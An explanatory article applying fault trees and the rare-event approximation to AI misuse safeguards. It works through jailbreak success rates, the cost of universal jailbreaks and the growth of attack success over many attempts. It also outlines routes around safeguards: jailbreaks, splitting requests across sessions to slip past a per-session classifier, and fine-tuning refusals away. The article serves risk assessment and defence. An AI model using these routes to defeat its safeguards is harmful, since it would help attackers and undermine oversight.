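# The rare-event approximation when AI safeguards are likely to fail

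## Fault trees, cut sets and importance measures

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), often called probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), is a set of methods for estimating how likely a complex system is to cause serious harm, and by which routes. Its best-known users are nuclear engineers, who use it to estimate how often a reactor core might be damaged and which pumps, valves and generators contribute most to that frequency. The analyst breaks an accident down into small failures, gives each a probability, and combines the probabilities according to which combinations of failures would cause the accident.

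Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to borrow these methods. A company that sells access to a powerful AI model usually uses several safeguards against misuse. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs a separate program called a content classifier to screen requests and answers, and monitors accounts for suspicious patterns. It may also screen customers before giving them the more sensitive services. An attacker normally has to get past more than one of these safeguards, much as a reactor accident normally requires both a pump and its backup to fail.

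AI safeguards, though, can fail far more often than nuclear components. A pump may fail to start once in a thousand demands, while refusal training can fail almost every time against somebody who keeps trying. Nuclear analysts rely on two shortcuts that work well only when failures are rare. They estimate the probability of an accident by adding up the probabilities of the failure combinations that cause it, which is called the rare-event approximation, and they rank components by how much this total changes when each one fails. Whether either shortcut also works for AI safeguards depends on how it is calculated.

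### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways in which one unwanted event, called the top event, can come about. Analysts draw the top event at the top of the page. Beneath it they draw the failures that could produce it, then the failures that could produce those, and they stop at basic events, which they have no reason (or no data) to split further. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) cautions that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst judges credible and that bear on the top event. It also notes that the tree is a qualitative model, with no numbers in it until someone adds them.

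Gates join the levels of the tree. Backups appear as AND gates, where the upper event occurs only if all the lower events occur. In one of the handbook's examples, a plant loses all its on-site direct-current power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. Alternative ways to fail appear as OR gates, where any one lower event is enough to cause the upper event. For example, a valve may be stuck closed because of a hardware fault, a human error or a test.

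An event tree runs in the opposite direction, starting from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and branching at each safety system according to whether that system works or fails. Each path through the tree is one possible accident sequence or one way the plant avoids an accident. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches an AI version, which starts when a developer releases a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes and lacks sufficient safeguards. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the new attack, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure, with outcomes that range from a minor disruption to a widespread power failure. Analysts often use an event tree to set out the order of events and fault trees to estimate the chance that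 each safety system fails.

*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) traces fault trees to the 1961 analysis of a missile launch control system, whereas *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) credits the nuclear industry. Jackson and colleagues describe the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a US government report also known as WASH-1400, as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

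In the same year the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began teaching its staff and contractors a short course on the subject. More than 200 people had taken it by the time Vesely and colleagues turned the material into the *Fault Tree Handbook*, which the NRC published in January 1981. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry took up PRA after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the NRC's handbook became the leading technical source on fault trees. An early calculation had given an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which put NASA off quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

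### Minimal cut sets

Analysts reduce a large fault tree to its minimal cut sets to make the dangerous combinations of failures easier to see. A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event leaves a group that no longer causes the top event. The power-supply tree above has one minimal cut set, which consists of the failures of both generators and the battery.

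Jahanian works through a larger case, an industrial shut-off system with two detection paths and two valves. One path consists of two sensors and a logic unit, and it fails if any of the three fails. The other consists of a sensor and a relay, and it fails if either fails. The whole system fails if both paths fail or if both valves fail. To find the cut sets, Jahanian uses a procedure with the name MOCUS, which starts from a table containing only the top event and works downwards:

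- Replace the output of an OR gate with its inputs, each on a row of its own.
- Replace the output of an AND gate with its inputs, side by side on the same row.
- When only basic events remain, delete any row that contains the whole of another row.

Each of the three failures on the first path pairs with each of the two on the second, which makes six rows, and the pair of valves makes a seventh. No row contains another, so the system has seven minimal cut sets of two events each.

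### Adding the cut sets

Two rules turn a list of cut sets into a probability. If the failures in a cut set are independent, meaning that one failure does not change the chance of another, their probabilities multiply:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

For alternatives, the rule is addition with a correction:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The correction is needed because the sum double-counts the cases in which both events occur. With three cut sets, the analyst adds the three probabilities, subtracts the overlap of each pair, and adds back the overlap of all three. This inclusion-exclusion formula is exact, but the number of terms grows quickly, from 127 for 7 cut sets to more than a million for 20.

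The rare-event approximation keeps only the first step. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, then

P(top event) ≈ Q₁ + Q₂ + Q₃ + …

The sum of the cut set probabilities is never lower than the true probability of harm, because it counts every harmful outcome at least once, and again for each further cut set that occurs in it. Jahanian treats the sum as a conservative upper bound that is easy to calculate but may overestimate. Jahanian's derivation assumes that the single probabilities add up to at least as much as the probabilities of the pairwise overlaps, which can fail when the probabilities are high. For example, if ten cut sets are all certain to occur, the single probabilities add up to 10 and those of the 45 pairs add up to 45. The bound still holds in such cases because the counting argument doesn't depend on this assumption.

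For reactor hardware the overlaps are tiny. Citing the Reactor Safety Study, Vesely and colleagues put the failure rates of active components, such as pumps and relays, generally above 1 in 10,000 demands. Passive components, such as pipes and welds, generally fail less often than that, and the two kinds commonly differ by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. If two independent cut sets each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, the probability that both occur is one in a million. The sum of 2 in 1,000 is therefore too high by about one part in 2,000, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of a pump's failure rate.

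The rare-event approximation is also accurate for Jahanian's shut-off system, whose valves fail with a probability of about 1 in 150 and sensors about 1 in 1,100. The probabilities of its seven cut sets add up to roughly 1 in 22,000, and the exact failure probability is lower by less than one part in ten thousand.

The same habit appears in the older literature. The *Fault Tree Handbook* distinguishes the ordinary OR gate from an "exclusive" one, which rules out the case in which both inputs occur, but advises that the numerical difference is generally too small to matter. That advice is sound for components that rarely fail, such as valves, but it would be poor for two events that each happen half the time. Their probabilities add up to 1, while the true chance of at least one event is 0.75 if they are independent.

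### A running example with four safeguards

A small example lets readers check every later calculation by hand. The top event is that a determined attacker obtains harmful help from an AI system. The system has four safeguards, and each basic event is the failure of one of them.

| Basic event | Symbol | Failure probability (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training fails | R | 0.95 |
| The content classifier fails | C | 0.40 |
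| Account monitoring fails | M | 0.60 |
| Customer screening fails | S | 0.30 |

These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real company's safeguards. Each is the chance that a safeguard fails at some point during a campaign, meaning all of one attacker's attempts toward one goal. For now, we assume the four failures are independent.

The attacker has three routes to harmful help:

- **A request in one session.** The attacker asks outright, perhaps with a jailbreak, a form of words that gets round the model's refusals. The model has to comply and the classifier has to miss the exchange, so R and C must both fail.
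- **A request spread over sessions.** The attacker splits the task into harmless-looking pieces. The example assumes that the classifier examines one session at a time and so gives no protection here. The remaining barriers are the model's refusals and the monitoring of the account, so R and M must both fail.
- **A customised model with refusals removed.** Some developers let approved customers retrain a model for their own purposes, and retraining can strip out the refusals. Refusal training then offers no protection at all. The attacker has to pass customer screening and get the answers past the classifier, so S and C must both fail.

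In the fault tree, each route is an AND gate with two inputs, and an OR gate joins the three routes under the top event:

Top event = (R and C) or (R and M) or (S and C)

The MOCUS procedure replaces the OR gate with three rows and then each AND gate with its two inputs. The resulting cut sets are {R, C}, {R, M} and {S, C}. All three are minimal, because no single failure is enough to cause the top event.

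The list is complete. Four events form six pairs, and the three that are not listed all leave the attacker blocked. If only R and S fail, the classifier still stops both the single-session request and the customised model, while monitoring stops the request that the attacker has spread out. If only C and M fail, the standard model still refuses and screening keeps the attacker away from the customised one. If only M and S fail, the attacker gets a model without refusals but cannot get its answers past the classifier. Any three failures include at least one listed pair, so there are no larger minimal cut sets.

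The cut sets in this tree share members, since R and C each appear in two of them. The failures are also so likely that multiplying the probabilities within each of the three pairs and adding the products gives 1.07, which exceeds 1 and so cannot be the probability of harm.

The example uses a single event C for the classifier on two routes, although a classifier might do better or worse on the output of a customised model. Vesely and colleagues advise analysts to include such dependencies in the definition of an event, as "B given that A has occurred". An analyst with separate measurements for the two routes should split C into two events.

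### Four measures of importance

Once the analyst has a probability for the top event, they can ask which component matters most. "Matters" can mean several things, so there are several importance measures. The four usual ones compare the same three quantities. P is the present probability of the top event. P(i fails) is the probability of the top event after the analyst sets component i's failure probability to 1, and P(i works) is the probability of the top event after the analyst sets that failure probability to 0.

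**Birnbaum importance** = P(i fails) − P(i works)

Birnbaum importance is the change in the top-event probability when component i goes from certain to work to certain to fail. Haugen and Rausand's *Importance of Basic Events* explains that the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed it in 1969 as the derivative of the top-event probability with respect to the component's own failure probability, q. A large value means that a small change in q has a comparatively large effect on the top-event probability. The measure depends on the rest of the tree and not on the current value of q, which Haugen and Rausand note some may regard as a weakness. They also describe how an analyst can calculate the measure from rough estimates, then focus on collecting good data for the components that score highest.

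**Risk achievement worth (RAW)** = P(i fails) / P

RAW is the factor by which risk would rise if the component always failed. Haugen and Rausand interpret it as a measure of how important it is to maintain the component's current reliability. A backup generator that almost never fails may contribute little to today's risk and still have a very high RAW, because losing it would leave the plant exposed. The probability of the top event cannot exceed 1 even when the component has failed, so RAW cannot exceed 1/P, where P is the top event's current probability. In a reactor, P is so small that RAW stays far below this limit, but when safeguards are weak, P is large and the limit is low enough to constrain RAW.

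**Risk reduction worth (RRW)** = P / P(i works)

RRW is the factor by which risk would fall if the component became perfect. A value of 1 means that perfecting the component would not reduce risk.

**Fussell-Vesely importance (FV)** = (P − P(i works)) / P

FV is the share of the present risk that would disappear if the component never failed. Since RRW = 1 / (1 − FV), the two measures carry the same information and always rank components in the same order. The risk that would disappear equals the component's failure probability multiplied by its Birnbaum importance, so FV is high for components that are both influential and unreliable.

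Sources use the name Fussell-Vesely for different measures. Haugen and Rausand call the share above "criticality importance" and reserve "Fussell-Vesely" for the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the component has occurred, given that the top event has occurred. When failures are rare, the two measures are almost equal, which may be why many users never notice the difference.

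### How AI risk models combine probabilities

Regulators have started to ask for this kind of analysis. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to carry out systemic risk modelling with "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define them. Several groups have proposed methods, which differ in how they combine probabilities.

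*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework in which assessors work through a taxonomy of hazards and trace a causal pathway from each feature of an AI system to a harm in the world. The probabilities along a pathway multiply. In the paper's simplified example, the chance of a harmful scenario is the chance that a capability exists, times the chance that somebody misuses it if it exists, times the chance that harm follows from the misuse.

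The assessor then places the result in one of nine likelihood bands, most of them a factor of ten wide, and uses a table to convert likelihood and severity into a risk level. The framework reports the highest risk level found in any scenario and does not sum risk across scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues choose the maximum so that less serious scenarios do not dilute the worst one.

Taking the maximum avoids the overshoot but ignores the extra chance of harm from having several routes open at once. The bands are also coarse in the range where assessing AI safeguards requires detail. The top band runs from odds of 1:1 down to 1:10, so all four failure probabilities in the running example would fall inside or above it. The framework is better suited to a first survey of many hazards than to a comparison of four unreliable safeguards.

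*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a more numerical method developed by SaferAI, the organisation behind the review by Touzet and colleagues. The method models a risk such as AI-assisted cybercrime using four kinds of quantity: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step of an attack, and the damage from a successful attack. It combines these in a Bayesian network, a graph in which each event's probability depends on the events leading into it. Experts supply a range for each input. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a value from every range and calculates the result, and the spread of results shows how uncertain the answer is.

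Murray and colleagues considered fault trees and event trees as the main way to combine the numbers. They liked the transparency but judged trees weaker at handling feedback, shared causes and uncertain inputs, so they kept pieces of fault and event trees inside the larger network. Steps that must all succeed multiply. For alternative paths they do not add. They use

P(success) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

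where P₁, P₂ and so on are the success probabilities of the separate paths. This result can never exceed 1, but it is correct only if the paths are independent. Murray and colleagues deal with that condition explicitly: where paths share a step, they calculate the shared step directly instead of combining path totals. In the running example that rule would apply at once, because two routes share the failure of refusal training and two share the failure of the classifier.

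The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, which draws on a meeting of 22 experts, compares SaferAI's method with a second proposal that also uses a Bayesian network. The second proposal estimates whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response from a company or government, such as a pause in deployment. Its network includes defences as events, so their successes and failures enter the calculation directly.

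The experts reached no consensus on whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or another method best suits a given class of AI risk. Jackson and colleagues also report that most current models assume independent inputs and that this assumption is rarely justified. A Bayesian network can represent dependence between inputs, but only if the modeller specifies it.

Models that use simulation or Bayesian networks avoid this error because they don't add cut set probabilities. No published AI risk model appears to add them, although the literature is young and scattered, so one may exist.

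The nearest thing to a fault tree for AI systems is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains one for an AI agent that writes product code. It sets a limit of 1 in 20,000 on harms that arise without human malice and allots 1 in 40,000 each to harms from mistakes and harms from scheming, in which the agent works covertly against its operators. This reverses the rare-event approximation, which adds the probabilities of separate causes to estimate the total. Splitting the limit this way is safe because the sum cannot understate the total, and at such low probabilities it overstates the total only slightly.

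Problems arise when an analyst applies the nuclear toolkit unchanged to the failure probabilities of AI safeguards. This is a plausible step, because Touzet and colleagues recommend minimal cut sets for deciding which AI risks to quantify and mitigate first, and mature software is available to process them. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) manual for the PRA program SAPHIRE, for example, gives formulas for calculating the top-event probability from the minimal cut sets. An analyst who uses such a program, or the cut-off values that nuclear engineers use to decide which components count as important, also adopts the assumption that failures are rare.

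## Set a failure probability for each safeguard

The running example assumes that refusal training fails with a probability of 0.95 and the content classifier with a probability of 0.40. For a real system, the analyst has to get these numbers from tests, and tests of the same model can give very different results. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4% of requests under attack. In the running example, using the lower figure for refusal training would give the single-session route a probability of about 0.001, and using the higher figure would give it a probability of about 0.40.

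Both figures are correct, since a safeguard's failure probability is defined only once the analyst specifies who is attacking, how many attempts they make and which layers of protection are active. Nuclear analysts can mostly skip this step because nobody is trying to make a pump fail, so its record on past demands is a fair guide to how it will perform on the next one.

The failure probability also depends on the kind of request. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are networks of computers that imitate the target of an attack. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of these tasks. An earlier joint US-UK evaluation of Kimi K3, published by the US standards agency NIST, also found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage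 of security flaws. Applying the 0.3% from direct requests to this kind of work would understate the failure rate by a factor of about 300.

### Rates for a single attempt

The simplest quantity to measure is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, lists this chance for 54 models. Gray Swan runs jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, some in a single message and some over several turns. It collects attacks through public competitions and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

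In its reports from mid-November 2026, the chance that one attempt at chemical misuse would break the model was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, 2.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological misuse, the rates were 6.2%, 3.3% and 2.9%, in the same order. Rates varied more in a competition that Gray Swan ran later that month with 24 models, where 0.3% of attempts broke GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% broke Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

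These rates come from deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, so they are not comparable with rates for direct requests. For example, comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro's 0.3% on direct requests with GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% under attack doesn't show which model is harder to break.

### The cost of a reliable break

A determined attacker usually wants a method that keeps working, and some testers measure how much it costs to find one. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, did this for four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran several hundred thousand prompts through an automated toolkit, under the same conditions for every model, to look for "universal" jailbreaks, which it defines as those that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or cyber attacks. It then estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would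 spend to find one.

Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all the domains and $24 for cyber attacks alone. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. The cost therefore varied more than a hundredfold between models on sale at the same time. Developers have since released newer models, so the July 2026 figures are better evidence of the size of this spread than of where any company stands now.

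To turn a cost into a failure probability, an analyst has to choose a budget for the attacker. Suppose finding a break costs $58 on average and each dollar spent has the same chance of finding one. An attacker who spends $58 then succeeds about 63% of the time, and one who spends $174 succeeds about 95% of the time. Against a system with an average cost of $14,000, an attacker who spends $174 succeeds about 1% of the time. Both assumptions are rough, and FAR.AI warns that the dollar figures, which aren't market prices, measure how hard an attack is to find with its own tools.

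AISI measures how long experts need to get past a model's safeguards. Its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. But an expert needed only 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for a model released six months later. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

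The same report describes large differences between providers, categories of request and kinds of access. Biological misuse is among the best-defended categories, and AISI often found other categories much easier to break on the same model. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness to attack across models, so more capable models were not reliably safer. An analyst therefore can't borrow a failure rate from another company's model, another category of harm, or an older model on the assumption that the newer one must be better.

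### Which layers the test includes

Each basic event covers one safeguard, but many tests measure several at once. For example, if a developer's service blocks a harmful request, either the model itself or a separate classifier may have stopped it.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced the company's Safety Index on 1 December, shows why the test set-up matters. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developers' own endpoints, which customers also use, so the tests include any filter the developer runs there. It runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on local machines without safety classifiers, so those results depend on the model's own refusals. The article also distinguishes refusals by the service from refusals by the model. In the running example, a refusal by the service is a success for the classifier, C, and a refusal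 by the model is a success for refusal training, R.

Mixing the layers can count a safeguard twice. Suppose a tester attacks the complete service in the running example, with refusals and the classifier both active, and finds that single-session campaigns succeed 38% of the time. That figure already includes both safeguards, since 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. If the analyst enters it as the failure probability of refusal training alone and then multiplies by 0.40 for the classifier, the estimate for the route is about 0.15, which is too low by a factor of 2.5.

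The reverse problem arises when the classifier acts first. If it blocks a request before the model answers, the tester can't tell whether the model would have refused. To get a separate failure probability for each safeguard, the tester should measure refusals with the classifier off, then run the classifier on the exchanges in which the model complied. If the tester can access only the complete service, it is safer to treat the two safeguards as one basic event with one measured probability, at least on the routes where both apply.

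The analyst needs a model's refusal rate on harmful requests, preferably under attack, rather than its Safety Index score, which isn't a failure probability. The score combines four public evaluations with one that Artificial Analysis developed. It averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, giving more weight to refusals. Counting harmless requests keeps a model that refuses everything from ranking first, but it also means that models with different failure rates can get the same score. With two thirds of the weight on refusals, for example, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones would score 80. A model that refuses 75% and answers 90% would also score 80, although it fails to refuse harmful requests two and a half times as often.

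### What counts as a failure

A person or program has to judge whether each answer was harmful, and the choice of judge can change the measured success rate of an attack more than the choice of model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models with the same 50 harmful requests in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. One judge looked only for phrases typical of a refusal and counted every answer without them as a success. Another was a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answer was.

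On one family of attacks, the success rate was 96.0% when scored by the phrase-matching judge and 2.7% when scored by the language model. In one sample of 50 answers, 31 restated the request without refusing it or giving any help. The top event in the running example is that the attacker obtains harmful help, so 96.0% would be the wrong number to enter.

The more answers a judge grades, the more likely it is to raise at least one false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and the errors are independent, then a campaign of 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, which the tester would record as a broken safeguard. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge over the whole procedure, including the step that picks the most harmful-looking answer out of many.

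Correctly judging that the model complied doesn't establish how dangerous its answer is. AISI cautions that its compliance figures don't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Those questions belong in the definition of the top event or in a later part of the risk model, and shouldn't be used to lower q.

### From one attempt to a campaign

The failure probabilities in the running example cover a whole campaign, whereas Gray Swan's rates cover one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

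q = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Applied to Gray Swan's rates for chemical misuse, the formula gives:

| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 94% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 69% | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The models' failure probabilities differ fourfold at one attempt, less than twofold at 50, and almost not at all at 200. The 0.95 for refusal training in the running example corresponds to about 51 attempts at 5.7% each, or about 212 at 1.4% each.

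Tests that stop after one attempt can miss failures. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 harmful requests to the older model Llama 2 once, without any jailbreak, the language-model judge flagged no answers as harmful. When they sent each request 100 times without changing a word, the same judge flagged at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. In an informal check by hand, the share was about 42%.

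Account monitoring, by contrast, is less likely to fail over more attempts, because each attempt is another chance to detect the attacker. If monitoring catches each attempt with an independent probability of 1%, the chance that it misses all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.60, the value in the running example. Over 200 attempts, the chance falls to 0.13. The analyst has to use the same number of attempts for every safeguard in the tree. Otherwise, the calculation could combine a long campaign against the refusals with a short one against the monitoring, which no attacker could carry out.

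Multiplying campaign probabilities along a route is also valid only if the failures last. On the single-session route, both safeguards have to fail on the same exchange. Over 50 attempts, campaign probabilities of 0.95 and 0.40 correspond to about 5.8% and 1.0% per attempt. If each failure is a chance event that lasts for only one attempt, the probability that both safeguards fail on a given attempt is about 0.06%, and the probability that this happens at least once in 50 attempts is about 3%.

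The running example gives 38% for the same route because it treats each failure as permanent. A method that gets past one safeguard keeps working, so the attacker can combine it with a method that gets past the other. This assumption is reasonable for a reusable jailbreak. If the breaks are one-off lucky answers, the analyst should multiply the per-attempt rates first and then apply the formula to the product.

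### Why repeated attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that nobody learns from earlier attempts. In practice, several effects link the attempts, and some raise the result while others lower it.

Differences between requests lower the chance that repeated attempts succeed. Suppose a model's average break rate is 5.7% because one request in ten breaks 57% of the time and the other nine never break. After 50 attempts at a randomly chosen request, the chance of success is about 10%, whereas the formula gives 95%. The extra attempts add little because they go to requests that never break or have already broken.

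Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built a less extreme version of this idea into a forecasting method. They assume that the success probability varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Under this model the average chance of success on the first attempt is α / (α + β). After j failures on the same request, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

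α / (α + β + j)

Each failure makes it more likely that the request is a hard one, so the next attempt's chance of success keeps falling. If α = 0.4, a value from one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, then setting β = 6.62 gives the first attempt a 5.7% chance of success. After 50 failures, the next attempt has only a 0.7% chance. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 58%, compared with 95% under the independence formula, and even after 1,000 attempts it is about 87%.

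For large numbers of attempts, the share of requests that remain unbroken shrinks in proportion to n to the power −α. A tester who has measured the success rate after n attempts can therefore estimate it after a larger number, N:

success after N ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n) × (n / N)^α

If 100 attempts break 60% of the requests and α is 0.4, then 1,000 attempts should break about 84%. Feng and colleagues used this method to predict success at 1,000 attempts from 100 per request. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that an attack that succeeds less often than another on the first attempt could overtake it by the fifteenth, so a ranking of attacks at one attempt may not hold for a campaign. The fitted values of α and β apply only to the requests, attack and judge in the test, so the analyst must refit them when any of these changes.

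Attackers' success rates differ too. Gray Swan gives figures for 4,508 red teamers, people who try to break a system to test it, who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8% of the messages produced a break. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, and if each had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone sending that many would almost certainly succeed at least once. But only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever achieved a break, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, so the totals don't show how much of the gap comes from skill and how much from persistence. Either way, 2.8% poorly describes any particular person's chances.

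An attacker who studies each refusal can improve the next attempt, so p rises during the campaign. If p starts at 1.4% and doubles halfway through, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 65%, compared with 51% if p stays constant. The headline costs in FAR.AI's tests are for a low-effort attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten for some models.

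Attackers can also switch requests, whereas Feng and colleagues' model covers repeated attempts at one fixed request. An attacker may be able to reach the same goal through several different requests and will use whichever one the AI answers. A test that scores each request separately understates that attacker's chances.

Reusing a jailbreak matters most when the attacker needs many answers. If each attempt independently had a 5.7% chance of success, collecting 20 harmful answers would take about 350 attempts on average. Once an attacker has found a universal jailbreak, more than three quarters of their requests in the domain succeed with it.

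Defenders can lower the attacker's odds. They may ban the account, and companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). An attacker whose campaign lasts for weeks may therefore face a different system by the end.

If the attacker repeats the same attack on the same request and the defender does not respond, the independence formula gives an upper limit when p is an average over requests of unequal difficulty. If the attacker can learn or switch requests, the formula gives neither an upper nor a lower limit. It is better to measure campaigns directly by giving several testers the same goal, budget and access, and counting how many succeed. If that is too expensive, the analyst can extrapolate with Feng and colleagues' method and treat the result as a low estimate for an attacker who adapts.

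### Where failure is close to certain

Refusal training on an open-weight model has a failure probability q close to 1 against anyone with modest technical skill. AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals and that whoever runs the model can disable the monitoring around it. Near-certain failure is also a good assumption for weakly defended commercial models when the attacker can spend a few hundred dollars, and for most systems when the attacker is an expert with many hours to spare.

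A failure probability near 1 doesn't fit the best-defended systems against ordinary attackers. FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models tested, and ten independent attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards would together have only about a 13% chance of success. AISI found that expert testers eventually broke every system it had tested by late 2025, but that doesn't justify a q of 1 for a novice who gives up after an afternoon. One system may need separate fault trees for expert and novice attackers, with quite different probabilities.

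A test without any breaks doesn't justify a q of 0 either. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true break rate could still be as high as 0.3% per attempt at the usual 95% confidence level, and at that rate a campaign of 50 attempts would succeed 14% of the time. Entering 0 would also delete every route in the tree that depends on the safeguard failing, while a small upper limit would keep those routes.

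Most public measurements cover refusals and the filters around them. Account monitoring and customer screening appear to have no comparable public benchmark, so the analyst will probably have to rely on the developer's own tests or on expert judgement. For these safeguards, a wide range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

### What to record beside each number

A reviewer should be able to tell from the record what each q means and when it stops applying. Nguyen and colleagues recommend stating the success criterion, the limits on attempts, the attacker's access and the version of the judge. They also recommend reporting success at several numbers of attempts, since a curve gives much more information than a single point. The record should also include the date and model version, because a fix can quickly make a measured rate obsolete.

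For refusal training in the running example, an illustrative record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Refusal training fails at least once in a campaign |
| Attacker | One determined person with an ordinary paid account and no specialist training |
| Attempts | 50, each a new conversation |
| Goal and requests | One category of harm, with the list of test requests on file |
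| Layers active | Refusal training only; classifier and account monitoring off |
| Success | A specific, usable answer, which a human expert has confirmed |
| Measured rate | 5.8% per attempt |
| Conversion | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives 0.95; assumes independent attempts |
| How long a break lasts | The rest of the campaign |
| Range | 0.58 if requests vary in difficulty; near 1 if the attacker learns |
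| System and date | Exact model version, settings and day of the test |

The record should also describe how serious a break is, because two safeguards with the same q can fail in very different ways. One might let through an occasional vague answer, while the other gives the attacker dependable expert help. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks by how much capability they give the attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The proposal is modelled on the scoring system that security teams already use for software flaws.

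## Test whether cut-set probabilities can be added

In the running example, the three cut sets have probabilities of 0.38 (R and C, a request in one session), 0.57 (R and M, a request spread over sessions) and 0.12 (S and C, a customised model). These add up to 1.07, but the exact probability that the attacker obtains harmful help is 0.728, so the rare-event approximation is 47% too high.

A total above 1 is obviously wrong. If all four failure probabilities were half as large, the sum would be 0.268, which looks plausible, but the exact value would be 0.225. The size of the error depends on how often several cut sets occur together.

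### Where the excess comes from

Suppose refusal training, the classifier and account monitoring all fail during a campaign, but customer screening works. Two routes are then open to the attacker, so the sum includes the probability of this outcome twice, once in the 0.38 and once in the 0.57. If all four safeguards fail, three routes are open and the sum includes the probability of that outcome three times.

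By the inclusion-exclusion formula, the excess for three cut sets is

sum − P(top event) = overlaps of pairs − overlap of all three

Each overlap is the probability that every safeguard in the cut sets concerned fails:

| Routes open together | Safeguards that must all fail | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One session, spread over sessions | R, C, M | 0.228 |
| One session, customised model | R, C, S | 0.114 |
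| Spread over sessions, customised model | R, M, S, C | 0.0684 |
| All three | R, C, M, S | 0.0684 |

The overlap of two routes includes the failure probability of a shared safeguard only once. The first overlap is therefore 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.228. Multiplying 0.38 by 0.57 would count the 0.95 for refusal training twice and give 0.217.

The three pairs add up to 0.4104, and 1.07 − 0.4104 + 0.0684 = 0.728. The last two rows of the table cancel because both describe the outcome in which all four safeguards fail. The remaining excess, 0.228 + 0.114 = 0.342, comes entirely from pairs of routes that share a safeguard.

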